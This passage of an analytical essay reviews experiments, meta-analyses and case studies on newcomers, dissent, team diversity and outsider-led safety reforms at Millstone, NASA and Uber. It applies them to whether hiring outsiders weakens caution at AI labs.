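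Part of the reason is simple probability. Suppose each person who knows a fact has an independent chance $p$ of mentioning it. If $n$ people know it, the chance that somebody will bring it up is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each person independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to only one person has a 30% chance of coming up. The chance rises to 66% for a fact known to all three members of a committee, and to 97% for one known to all ten members of a larger committee. Adding people with the same background therefore makes shared knowledge dominate the discussion even more. Concern for reputation adds to this imbalance, because people tend to rate a colleague as more capable when she mentions things they already know. Leaders and recognised experts need this approval less and bring up their private information more freely, but a new employee has neither a leader's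 position nor recognised expertise.

In June 2026, Phlegar, del Rosario and colleagues published an experiment testing whether it matters if the person with the crucial facts is new to the group. As the technology news site Silicon Canals describes it, two people spent five minutes in an online chatroom discussing what makes a good airline pilot, while a third, the newcomer, watched a nature video. The three then had ten minutes to choose one of four pilot applicants. The notes given to all three made the best applicant look like the worst, but one person also had information that revealed the mistake. Across 370 teams, 28.7% chose correctly when an original member had this information, compared with 15% when the newcomer had it.

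Choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time, so the teams barely beat chance when an original member knew the answer and did worse than chance when the newcomer did. In a pilot test, people who had all the information chose the best applicant 75% of the time. The researchers also told some participants that they had scored highly on a test of judging people. Teams chose correctly 23.5% of the time when the informed member had this status and 16% when they did not, but the difference was too uncertain to count as an effect. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and typing in a chatroom gives a newcomer few ways to establish credibility. Still, five minutes of acquaintance was apparently enough to make teams less likely to use the third person's knowledge. An experienced engineer joining a team that has worked together for five years could face a much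 larger disadvantage, though her job title may help.

The two newcomer experiments are more consistent than they first appear. In the murder mystery, an outsider made the old members think harder about evidence they could already discuss. In the pilot task, the team needed the newcomer's knowledge but usually failed to use it. A lab that expects outsiders to supply missing knowledge is relying on the second process, which is more difficult.

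### Real disagreement and appointed critics

Groups whose members hold different information are more likely to find the right answer if they disagree before the discussion starts. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, the group almost never found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even if every member was wrong at first, and better still if one member already favoured the right candidate. The researchers traced the improvement mainly to more intense discussion, and partly to members giving less of their attention to facts that everyone knew or that supported their first choice.

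A dissenter can therefore be useful without being right. Suppose an outsider thinks a new AI model is safe to release and a founder thinks it is too dangerous, but both have missed the same security hole. Their argument might lead the team to examine the model closely enough to find the hole. People who fear dilution sometimes overlook this benefit because they focus on whether the newcomer's opinion is correct.

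A lab could ask a loyal employee to play devil's advocate, arguing against the favoured plan whatever she really thinks, but this may help less than real disagreement. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared the two in groups of three, drawn from 201 employees and managers of companies and public bodies. Some groups agreed about a decision beforehand, others contained a minority who really disagreed, and some of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The groups could then ask for further information, and those that already agreed tended to seek material supporting their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly by making the groups less confident.

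Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) studied the same question in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. Some groups heard a dissenter who seemed to believe her argument, and others heard someone who had been asked to play devil's advocate. The real dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate, including one whose actual beliefs matched her assigned position. In related work that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could encourage people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. People may feel they have dealt with the objections once they have heard someone act them out.

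Appointed critics can still help. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than those that relied only on an expert's recommendation. A lab can use the technique on the day of a release decision without recruiting anyone. Real dissent is better, but it need not come from an outsider. In the experiments, it came from ordinary participants who had reached different conclusions. Two founders who sincerely disagree about whether racing ahead makes the world safer could help a discussion as much as a newcomer could, if they voice their disagreement. If a lab hires an outsider expressly to challenge everyone, her colleagues may come to treat her objections as part of her job, much as they would a devil's advocate's.

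### When groups adopt a newcomer's methods

A newcomer with operational skill, such as an engineer who knows a better way to control changes to software, has to persuade a team to give up its current way. *Knowledge Transfer between Groups via Personnel Rotation* (Kane, Argote and Levine, 2005) reports an experiment that recreated this situation. Groups of three folded paper sailboats on a small production line, then one member moved to another group, taking her old group's routine with her. Some newcomers brought a better routine than the one in use, and others brought a worse one. The researchers also led some groups to feel that they and the newcomer belonged to one larger team.

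Groups that shared this identity were more likely to adopt the newcomer's routine if it was better, while groups without it tended to reject even a better routine. A shared identity therefore helped people judge the routine on its merits, rather than making them accept whatever a teammate suggested. An engineer who has no long-standing worry about AI risk but clearly sees herself as part of the lab may have a better chance of changing its routines than a consultant who doesn't see himself that way. This favours hiring for a sense of common purpose. But groups could see the differences between the sailboat routines within minutes, while a safer release process may just look slower for years.

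The findings on identity are in tension with the murder mystery experiment, where it helped that the newcomer came from somewhere else, but both could hold in the same company. The original members made better use of evidence because an outsider was present, but they did not have to adopt her way of working. March's model, in which slow socialisation preserves what recruits know, allows for a similar compromise. A newcomer could share the lab's purpose while keeping the professional habits she learned elsewhere.

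A group's history also affects whether it listens to newcomers. In *Minority Influence in Work Teams*, Choi and Levine (2004) had newcomers propose a new strategy to teams working on an air-surveillance task. Teams were more receptive if they had just failed, and if the experimenters had assigned their existing strategy instead of letting them choose it. A successful lab whose founders chose its strategy resembles the less receptive teams on both counts. Rink, Kane and colleagues (2013) reviewed fifty years of research and found that groups used newcomers' knowledge relatively rarely. *Copy the In-group* describes an online game in which 540 adults preferred to copy members of their own group, even though the groups were assigned arbitrarily. This preference outweighed how reliable they thought the others were.

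A lab might try to avoid these problems by sending its own trusted people elsewhere and bringing them back. Gruenfeld, Martorana and Fan (2000) tested a similar arrangement in *What Do Groups Learn from Their Worldliest Members?* Students worked in stable groups, and some spent a period with another group before returning. Their original groups then made less direct use of their ideas than before, although their return seemed to prompt new thinking among the members who had stayed. Time away may therefore reduce the influence that made an insider a promising messenger.

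### How large a minority must be

Several newcomers together might change a group's norms even when one has little influence. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a minority must be to change an established convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired to name a face in a photograph and earned money if their answers matched. After a group had settled on one name, the researchers added a minority of people working for them who always used the same alternative name. Minorities that made up at least about 25% of the group changed the convention, and smaller ones did not.

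A simplified model shows why a small increase in the committed share of a group can matter so much. Suppose a person switches to the new name only if at least seven of her last twelve partners used it. If 15% of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, she has about a 0.07% chance of switching. With 25% committed, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly twenty times higher. Each person who switches makes the people she meets next more likely to switch, so a change that starts slowly can spread through the whole group. The exact threshold depends on how long people remember past encounters, and there is no reason to expect it to be exactly 25% in a company.

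The mechanism works equally well for better and worse conventions. A quarter of a lab's engineers might make incident review routine by insisting on it in every project, or might do the same for releasing products before testing has finished. Outsiders would dilute a lab's cautious habits this way only if they persisted in a different practice, and most may have no such commitment. In the experiment, uncommitted people followed the convention around them. A lab could therefore keep its cautious habits even with a large majority of outsiders, as long as those habits were already established and few people pushed against them.

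Anthropic's growth makes that last condition harder to rely on. At most 18% of its staff in September 2026 had been there since the end of 2024. If cautious habits lapsed and only these veterans were committed to restoring them, there would be too few veterans to reach the experiment's threshold. New employees might also meet so many other new employees that they never learned the old convention, which the experiment did not test. However, everyone in the experiment had equal influence. Founders who control promotions and approve releases can do far more to maintain a convention than the same number of other employees. A written rule that software enforces can also have a large effect.

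### From short tasks to companies

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two, and their participants had little to lose by speaking up. An employee who challenges a release may annoy the people who decide her pay, and she may own stock whose value depends on the product. Over several years she can also build a reputation, which a newcomer in a chatroom cannot, so both her influence and her reasons to stay silent may be greater than those of the participants. Experimenters also assigned people to groups, while AI labs choose among applicants who have already decided they want to work there.

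The tasks usually had a right answer, such as the culprit in the fictional murder, so researchers could count how many groups found it. Jarrett reported that groups do better on problems of this kind than on decisions where they must reach a shared judgement. A lab deciding how much risk is acceptable has no right answer to check against, so the experiments are better evidence of whether it would notice a fault than of whether it would pay to fix it.

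Newcomers may also outnumber longer-serving staff at a lab, whereas Phillips and colleagues added one outsider to three friends. The person who stands out in a team may then be an early employee with a long-held fear of AI catastrophe. The social awkwardness that made the fraternity members think harder might work in her favour, or her colleagues might ignore what she knows, as the chatroom teams did with their newcomers.

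One field experiment, *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?*, has followed real new hires in schools, with a comparison group that received none. It found that new employees led existing teams to reflect more on their work and goals. Newcomers with an unfamiliar educational background had about the same effect as those who shared the existing staff's training, so being new seems to have been enough in this case. But the existing staff rated those with unfamiliar backgrounds as less competent and less cooperative, even though they performed just as well.

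## Studies of diversity and hiring in working teams and firms

Research in real workplaces covers many more teams than the experiments do, and follows some of them for years, but most of it is correlational. Researchers measure how much the members of each team differ and how well the team performs, then calculate the correlation between the two, which is negative if more varied teams tend to do worse. For their meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports, finding an average of 0.024.

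That average covers different kinds of diversity. The figure was 0.014 for demographic differences (such as age and gender), 0.020 for a cognitive category (which included education, personality and values), and 0.042 for job-related differences (professional function and length of service).

Earlier meta-analyses reached similar figures. In *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, Joshi and Roh studied teams in organisations and counted education as a job-related difference. Van Dijk and colleagues (2012) covered both job-related differences and less visible ones, such as values and personality. Triana and colleagues (2021) looked only at less visible differences, including culture.

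| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Job-related differences | Values, personality and similar traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joshi and Roh | 39 studies, 8,757 teams | 0.04 | not covered |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | 146 studies, 612 correlations | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Triana and colleagues | 94 studies, 280 correlations | not covered | −0.01 |
| Wallrich and colleagues | 615 reports, 2,638 correlations | 0.042 | no significant link for values |

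### How much a correlation of 0.04 matters

Suppose a very large company ranks 2,000 teams by how varied their members' job backgrounds are, and splits the list in half. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, the chance that a team from the more varied half is also in the better-performing half is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

With $r$ at 0.042, about 513 of the 1,000 more varied teams (51.3%) would be in the better half, compared with 500 if diversity made no difference. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter, and even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the number only to 532.

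Individual results varied much more than this average suggests. For job-related diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimated that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.150 and 0.233. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about 39% of them are negative. A manager who knows only that a team's job backgrounds have become more varied can therefore predict very little about whether the team will improve.

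Some kinds of work seem to benefit more from diversity. The average correlation was 0.058 in research and development teams, compared with 0.020 in others, and it was also higher where success depended on creativity. Job-related diversity had a stronger link with performance on complex tasks than on simple ones. Much of an AI lab's work is complex, creative research, but even 0.058 is a small correlation. The average correlation between the diversity of top management teams and their firms' financial results was only 0.011, which is not clearly different from zero. Joshi and Roh found that the effects doubled or tripled once they allowed for differences between industries, occupations and teams, which would bring their figure for job-related diversity to about 0.1.

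Most of these numbers don't show whether diversity affects performance. For example, a successful team may attract people from other departments, in which case performance increases diversity. Wallrich and colleagues acknowledged this problem but argued that a strong causal effect would probably have produced stronger correlations. They also had little evidence on whether a moderate amount of diversity works better than a lot. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports tested for such a pattern, and only one of those did so properly.

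### People who differ in function and values

Functional diversity appears to have a more positive link to performance than value diversity does. Van Dijk and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between functional diversity and performance in 39 studies. For value diversity, the average was −0.07, but this came from only 12 studies, and the true correlation could be zero. Wallrich and colleagues, with far more data, found a small positive link for functional diversity and no significant link for value diversity.

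Functional diversity may help teams less than observers think. In van Dijk and colleagues' data, its correlation with team performance was 0.12 when someone rated the performance and 0.06 when researchers used an objective measure, such as the number of correct answers. A lab's managers may likewise overestimate how much hiring people from other professions has helped.

Despite the near-zero result for values, Triana and colleagues found that teams whose members differed more in values, personality or culture had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worked together less well (−0.13), according to the summary by Wallrich and colleagues. The harm to teamwork was greater in executive teams. The more diverse teams did not perform noticeably worse on average, so either the conflict did little damage to performance or something else made up for it.

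An outsider who differs from the founding cohort in both function and values may therefore both help and hinder the team. Consider a hospital-software engineer who joins a team preparing to release a model. She notices that nobody has a tested way to withdraw the model if it misbehaves, because she learned in her hospital work never to update a system without one. She also argues against a two-week delay that her colleagues want for extra safety tests, because she thinks the danger they are testing for is far-fetched. The team gains a safeguard, but it also has to spend time on a dispute about priorities. That dispute may be useful, as the experiments on sincere dissent suggest, but it may also make the team less willing to listen to her about the safeguard afterwards. An engineer who shared the founders' worry would avoid the dispute, but she might not challenge a real error in their view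 of the danger.

None of these studies can settle whether outsiders dilute a lab's caution, partly because of how researchers measure diversity. The most common measure in Wallrich and colleagues' data was the Blau index,

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the team in category $k$. A team in which 10% of members have an AI-risk commitment scores $1-(0.1^2+0.9^2)=0.18$. So does a team in which 90% have one. People who fear dilution care a great deal about the difference between those two teams, but the index treats them as identical. The standard deviation, which researchers often use for traits measured on a scale, has the same limitation.

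### When differences line up

These averages also treat each difference separately, even though several differences may split a real team into the same groups. Researchers call such a split a faultline. For example, two teams of four might each have two machine-learning researchers and two security engineers, with two members of each team strongly committed to reducing AI risk. In the first team, both researchers have the commitment and neither engineer does, so profession and commitment divide the team in the same place. In the second, one researcher and one engineer have it.

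The Blau index gives both teams the same score for function and the same score for commitment. A common measure of faultline strength tells them apart. It looks for the division into two subgroups that explains the most difference between members:

$$\text{faultline strength}=\max_{\text{divisions}}\frac{\text{variation between the subgroups}}{\text{total variation}}.$$

In the first team, separating researchers from engineers also separates the committed from the uncommitted, so this division explains all the variation in function and commitment, and the strength is 1. In the other team, the same division explains all the variation in function but none in commitment, and no other division does better, so the strength is 0.5. A reactor-safety engineer who has long worried about AI is valuable partly because she has something in common with each side.

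Thatcher and Patel retracted their 2011 meta-analysis, *Demographic Faultlines*, after finding errors that they thought might affect its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*, so its figures should not be relied on. Both later worked on *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), which covered 168 studies and 24,953 teams. It distinguished dormant faultlines, which are potential divisions based on members' characteristics, from activated ones, which members notice. Teams with strong dormant faultlines had more conflict, but these faultlines had no direct link with performance. The harm depended on whether they were activated. The older view was that faultlines impair a team's performance, and *Organizational Demographic Faultlines* (2021) reported that most research supported it.

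A lab could have many dormant faultlines if its committed staff work mainly in research and its outsiders mainly in infrastructure and sales. These might not matter for months, until a safety researcher asks for a delay just before a launch, the sales team objects, and each side starts to explain the other's position by the kind of people they are. It is hard to estimate how likely this is, because many of the studies concern demographic faultlines, and a disagreement about whether the product could kill people may activate a faultline more easily than a difference in age would.

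### Boards with too many experts

Studies of whole firms come closer to the question of who should make a lab's most important decisions. The most encouraging one for supporters of outsider hiring is *When experts become liabilities*, by Almandoz and Tilcsik. They counted the domain experts on the boards of local banks in the United States, meaning directors whose main professional experience was in banking. *Experts on corporate boards*, an article by Almandoz about the research, contrasts one board where five of the ten directors were bankers with another that had only two.

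Almandoz and Tilcsik developed their theory by interviewing directors and chief executives. They argued that experts can become overconfident and set in their ways, and may be reluctant to challenge one another. These problems should matter most when past experience is a poor guide, such as when a bank is growing fast or operating in an unpredictable market. The researchers then tested the theory on data from more than 1,300 community banks over 17 years and found that banks with a higher proportion of experts on the board were more likely to fail (IESE Business School, 2016). They did not conclude that boards should do without experts, and a bank probably needs at least a couple of directors who know the industry well.

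Almandoz and Tilcsik measured survival, which is closer to reliability than to profit. They did not observe individual decisions, so they inferred bad judgement from the failures that followed. Selection might explain some of the pattern. Owners who plan to expand aggressively may recruit bankers to the board for their skill with complicated loans, in which case the ambition causes both the expert board and the collapse. A troubled bank may also appoint experts to rescue it. Following banks over time helps to show whether the experts or the trouble came first, but not what the owners intended. The period also included the 2008 financial crisis, when many banks failed for related reasons, so the failures provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

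If the study's result applies to AI labs, it concerns professional background rather than views on AI risk. The equivalent of a banker is an AI researcher, whether or not she fears catastrophe, and the outside directors presumably wanted their banks to survive as much as the bankers did. A lab that acted on the study would put a few people from other professions on the committee that approves releases, and could choose people who share its concern about AI risk.

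### Shared culture, steadiness and profit

People who want a lab to stay like-minded can point to research on strong corporate cultures, in which employees widely share and firmly hold the same values and norms. *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (Sørensen, 2002) examined whether firms with such cultures have steadier results. The study combined financial data with an earlier survey in which managers rated the strength of culture at other firms in their industry. For example, a firm could score highly if its managers often spoke of the company's way of doing things, or if it had made its values known through a creed.

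Sørensen measured reliability by how much a firm's financial performance varied. A firm with returns of 9%, 10% and 11% in three periods is more reliable than one with 2%, 10% and 18%, although both average 10%. In stable industries, firms with strong cultures had less variable performance. In volatile industries, that advantage disappeared. Sørensen drew on March's distinction between exploiting what an organisation already knows and exploring new possibilities. Shared assumptions help people coordinate and make small improvements, but they make it harder to notice that the environment has changed.

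AI is surely one of the volatile industries, so this finding is weak support for keeping a lab's staff alike. It doesn't do much to support hiring outsiders either, because a firm with a strong culture can lose its advantage without doing worse than other firms. The direction of causation is also unclear. Steady profits may give a firm time to build a strong culture, while a crisis may force it to replace its managers and abandon old habits. The managers who rated the firms may also have given higher scores to those they knew had performed consistently.

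In *Duality in Diversity*, Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava (2020) applied computational text analysis to employees' reviews of nearly 500 publicly traded firms on an employer-rating website. They measured how much employees of the same firm differed in how they saw its culture and, separately, how broad a range of cultural ideas each employee expressed.

A firm with four employees illustrates the distinction. If two describe the firm as careful and the other two describe it as fast, the pairs disagree and each person has a narrow view. If all four describe it as both careful and fast, the firm still contains the same two ideas, but the employees agree and each has a broad view.

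Firms whose employees disagreed more with each other tended to become less profitable, while firms whose employees each held a broader range of views tended to obtain more patents and have higher market values. Stanford Graduate School of Business summarised the implication as encouraging breadth within individuals while limiting disagreement between them, but also quoted Goldberg's warning that "we still don't know precisely what caused what". Falling profits could lead to layoffs that divide employees, and successful firms can afford to let people explore. People also choose whether to post a review, so reviewers may be angrier or happier than their colleagues.

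This suggests that a lab could teach its worried researchers to run dependable systems and its practical engineers the case for taking AI risk seriously, instead of balancing one group against the other. A fast-growing company may not have time for this. The training might also lead the engineers to adopt the founders' assumptions and stop questioning them, as fast socialisation did in March's model.

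Profit and patents don't measure how good a company's safety decisions are. If employees' disagreement about a lab's purpose delayed a launch by a month, and testers found a serious fault in that time, the lost revenue would still count against disagreement in Corritore and colleagues' data. More patents could count as a benefit even if inventing faster also led a lab to build dangerous systems sooner.

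### What experienced hires bring with them

The case for outsiders as a source of operational skill depends on how well experience transfers between employers. Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2009), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, studied this at two call centres of a large American insurance company. Their data covered 771 employees and job applicants, according to Ohio State University's *Previous work experience not always a positive for a new job*. The researchers compared employees' earlier experience with their performance evaluations and, separately, with ratings of their knowledge and skill.

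The researchers had separate ratings of skill, which let them detect two opposing effects. People with related experience knew more about the tasks, and this improved their performance. But among people with equal knowledge and skill, those with more related experience performed worse. Dokko and colleagues attributed this to habits, routines and expectations from people's old firms that did not suit the new one.

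A made-up example shows how the two effects can hide each other. Suppose that one more unit of related experience raises skill by 0.3 units, and that each unit of skill raises performance by 0.4. The benefit through skill is $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. If the same unit of experience also brings unsuitable habits that reduce performance by 0.10, the overall effect is only 0.02. A researcher who compared only experience and performance would conclude that experience hardly matters, and would miss two much larger effects in opposite directions. This may help explain a later result. Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019) reports that Van Iddekinge found only a very small relationship between people's earlier work experience and their performance in a new organisation.

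Dokko and colleagues measured individual job performance using the employer's evaluations. A supervisor who disliked unfamiliar habits could have given low scores to people whose methods worked well. Selection may also exaggerate the harm. An applicant with little experience has to impress a recruiter in some other way, perhaps by being unusually quick or likeable. Among those hired, the inexperienced may therefore have more of these other strengths, which would make the experienced look worse by comparison.

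The mechanism is plausible at an AI lab, even though call-centre work is very different from securing a model. An engineer from an online retailer knows how to release software in small steps, watch for errors and quickly restore the old version. That skill is useful from her first day, but her habit of treating every mistake as reversible could be dangerous, because a lab cannot recall a model once somebody has stolen a copy. Someone from a bank might have better habits for guarding the model but find it hard to work with researchers who change their systems every day. A lab can reduce the problem by telling experienced recruits which of their assumptions do not apply, provided that its own staff know which ones those are.

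Founders carry habits from old employers too. UC Santa Barbara's *Prior company affiliations* describes research by Beckman suggesting that teams do best when some members share a former employer and others come from elsewhere. People who have worked at the same company already know how to work together, while those from other companies bring different ideas. By this account, Anthropic's founders, as former OpenAI colleagues, had plenty of shared experience but little variety, which later hires could have added. The benefits in this research are commercial, and they may partly reflect the quality of the founders' idea, since a very promising one may make it easier to recruit good people from many companies.

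### From ordinary performance to rare catastrophes

These results are hard to apply to AI labs because a lab's worst possible mistake may never have happened before. Teams and firms learn about most aspects of their performance quickly. A salesperson sees whether customers buy, and a software team sees whether its product works. But a committee that approves a slightly too dangerous model may see nothing wrong for years and take that as proof of its good judgement.

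Researchers could learn little from counting catastrophic failures at AI labs, even if a better mix of people halved the risk. Suppose it cut each lab's annual chance of such a failure from 1% to 0.5%. The chance that five labs would go ten years without a catastrophe would be 60% at the higher risk and 78% at the lower one, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the mix had helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test, researchers would need about 4,700 years of observations from labs with the better mix and the same number from labs without it. Almandoz and Tilcsik could study failure because 1,300 banks over 17 years can provide up to about 22,000 years of observations.

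Steady performance in ordinary times can't replace such data. Sørensen's measure captures how much returns vary, and a company can have smooth returns while exposing itself to a rare disaster. An insurer that underprices earthquake cover will report regular profits until the earthquake. Similarly, a lab with a strong culture could have few outages and few arguments while everyone shares one wrong belief about how its models will behave.

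The bank study is the best guide of the four because its outcome was a severe failure that insiders had reason to avoid and sometimes did not foresee. However, bank failures are familiar. Regulators examine banks regularly, and directors of any profession can read about earlier collapses. A retired doctor on a bank's board can ask why the bank is lending so much to property developers and understand the answer. If she joined an AI lab's board, she might not know enough to ask the equivalent question, and the experts might not know the answer. But overconfidence among experts could be even more dangerous in a field with so few past failures to correct it.

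Bank failures and AI catastrophes also differ in whom they harm. When a bank fails, its owners lose their investment and its directors lose their positions, so outsiders and experts on the board have similar reasons to prevent it. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could mostly harm people with no connection to the company. An outside director who notices the danger must also be willing to give up revenue to protect strangers, and records of bank failures cannot show whether she would do so.

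## Outsiders brought into nuclear power, spaceflight and technology companies

Bank records show which boards were in charge when a bank collapsed, but not what directors said when they foresaw trouble. Accident investigators can learn more about what people said, because they interview those involved and read their documents. Their reports, and the accounts of people who did the work, show what some outsiders tried to change and how much power they had to do it.

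### New managers at Millstone

Northeast Utilities, which owned the three-reactor Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, had once been one of the industry's leading operators. Its performance began to decline in the early 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In January 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put all three reactors on its watch list, and in July it ruled that they could not restart without its permission. By then, Time magazine had published a cover story about the harassment of employees who raised safety concerns. In October the NRC issued an unprecedented order for the company to keep the reactors closed until it could demonstrate a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff can report problems without fear of reprisal.

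*Learning From Organizational Experience* (Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka, 2002) uses interviews to reconstruct the recovery. It quotes an NRC review which found that management had already heard about every problem the reviewers identified. The station's managers therefore had the information they needed but had failed to act on it.

Bruce Kenyon arrived from a South Carolina utility in September 1996 to run the nuclear business. He replaced much of the top team, and at his first public meeting with the NRC he called the organisation "essentially dysfunctional". He also agreed to create an employee panel to oversee how managers handled safety concerns and report directly to him.

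Early on, managers dismissed two contractors for poor performance. The head of the programme that investigated employees' concerns brought Kenyon evidence that the dismissals were improper, and Kenyon quickly reversed them. The vice president for operations had been tired of "whiners" and had not believed that anyone would harass a colleague for raising a safety concern. He later called the episode a watershed. Millstone then had a board of senior managers review every disciplinary action while a member of the employee panel observed.

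Kenyon also asked other utilities to take over some of the management, which Nuclear Engineering International says nobody had done before. Virginia Power, PECO Energy and Carolina Power & Light each led the recovery of one reactor. Northeast Utilities' trustees gave Marty Bowling, a Virginia Power vice president, the full authority of a company officer. He and 11 colleagues took temporary posts and trained local managers to succeed them. They sent most of Unit 2's licensed operators to see how Virginia Power ran its stations, and added an assistant manager for safety at Millstone, a post that had worked well at those stations.

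One recovery programme, which managed the configuration of the plant, required 300 people at each of two reactors for two years and cost more than $500 million. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999. The company closed Unit 1 permanently for economic reasons.

Carroll and colleagues credit new senior managers, outside intervention and an influx of outside employees with overcoming the old managers' defensiveness. Those managers were proud of a record built on technical excellence and assumed they already knew all they needed to. Employees had assumed they could not trust management, and they began to speak up after seeing how the new leaders responded to criticism. This resembles the murder mystery experiment, in which an outsider's arrival led the original members to make better use of what they already had, although the newcomers at Millstone also had the power to reverse a dismissal.

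The case is weaker evidence for hiring from other industries. Kenyon had spent his career in nuclear power and started his civilian career at Northeast Utilities, and the teams he brought in ran reactors elsewhere. The teams were new to this company's habits but already knew how a good nuclear plant worked. AI labs have no comparable group of people to hire who have spent decades running advanced AI safely.

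### Outside advice at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA had received plenty of outside advice on safety. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters that July, but its head had no direct authority, and other programmes and centres still funded safety work elsewhere. In 1990 Congress's auditors warned that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee,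 but NASA never centralised the funding.

In 1999 a team commissioned by NASA found that shuttle managers were using past success to justify greater risk, and judged the programme's culture "too insular". Three years later, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a function one of "three keys" to every launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two, so that it could stop any flight. The Board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent safety body needed the power to stop launch preparations.

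Technical excellence did not protect NASA from insularity, and may have encouraged it. The agency once had a reputation for the best safety engineering in the world. Yet foam had struck earlier shuttles without destroying one, and managers came to accept the strikes without a sound engineering reason. Columbia's last flight was the shuttle programme's 113th. If foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance that 112 flights would pass without such a loss would still be

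$$0.99^{112} \approx 0.32.$$

The record of safe landings was therefore poor evidence that the risk was acceptable. A group of excellent engineers can still mistake such a record for good evidence if each safe landing seems to confirm their skill.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineering team that assessed the damage during the shuttle's flight was well led and had the right people for the problem. But the Board also found that the team had a vague remit and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. An additional specialist from another industry would have faced the same obstacles.

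Outside reviewers were not always right either. In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the 1967 Apollo fire, reviewed the change and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. The Board later judged that the reforms of the mid-1990s had made the safety system weaker and more complex. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and NASA put less experienced ones into management positions. This is a form of dilution too, though NASA lost knowledge rather than concern about safety.

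An internal NASA review accepted that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence, but changing them was harder. NASA (2013) explained in one of its magazines that the Board's diagnosis was awkward to act on because even social scientists find "culture" an ambiguous term. In comments published by SpaceRef, some of the experts who reviewed the shuttle's return to flight said they believed the organisational problems were "still pervasive" in human spaceflight. They added that much of the workforce understood the problem, and mainly criticised its leaders.

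### Safety specialists at Uber

On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the history of her movements each time the label changed. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for a second because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. The employee in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over, had been watching her phone.

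The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found serious gaps in the unit's management. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was expected to do that work as well. A few months before the crash, the unit had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers seldom checked the videos of drivers unless someone reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. In testimony prepared for the Senate, the NTSB also said the unit lacked staff with backgrounds in safety management systems.

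A safety management system, which is standard in aviation, has four parts: safety policies, a process for finding and controlling risks, continuing checks that the controls work, and training and communication. Uber's self-driving unit shows why these checks matter. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for people crossing the road unexpectedly, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The hazard was well known inside the unit, but the software made no allowance for it. A specialist in safety management might have caught this omission without knowing much about machine learning, because the job would have included checking that each known hazard had a control.

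Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and commissioned internal and external reviews. It then created a separate safety department and hired someone with a long background in safety management to lead it. A specialist from aviation took over the operational safety team and began to build a safety management system, having already built one for a previous employer. Uber also moved the safety and training teams out of the operations department and made them independent of the people developing and testing the cars. Any employee could now report a concern and request a halt to testing.

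These changes address the faults the NTSB found, but there is little evidence of how much the new people achieved. Uber also fixed the software, reactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking system and restored two-person crews. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian, so the software change alone would have prevented this crash. The specialists would have contributed by catching the next fault, which might look quite different.

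Their work also needed time. In May 2019 Uber expected the safety management system to take four to five years to implement fully, but it sold the unit to a rival, Aurora, in January 2021. By the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour, down from 45 before the crash. A lack of further deaths under those conditions would be weak evidence about its safety culture.

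### Executives at Twitter and Boeing

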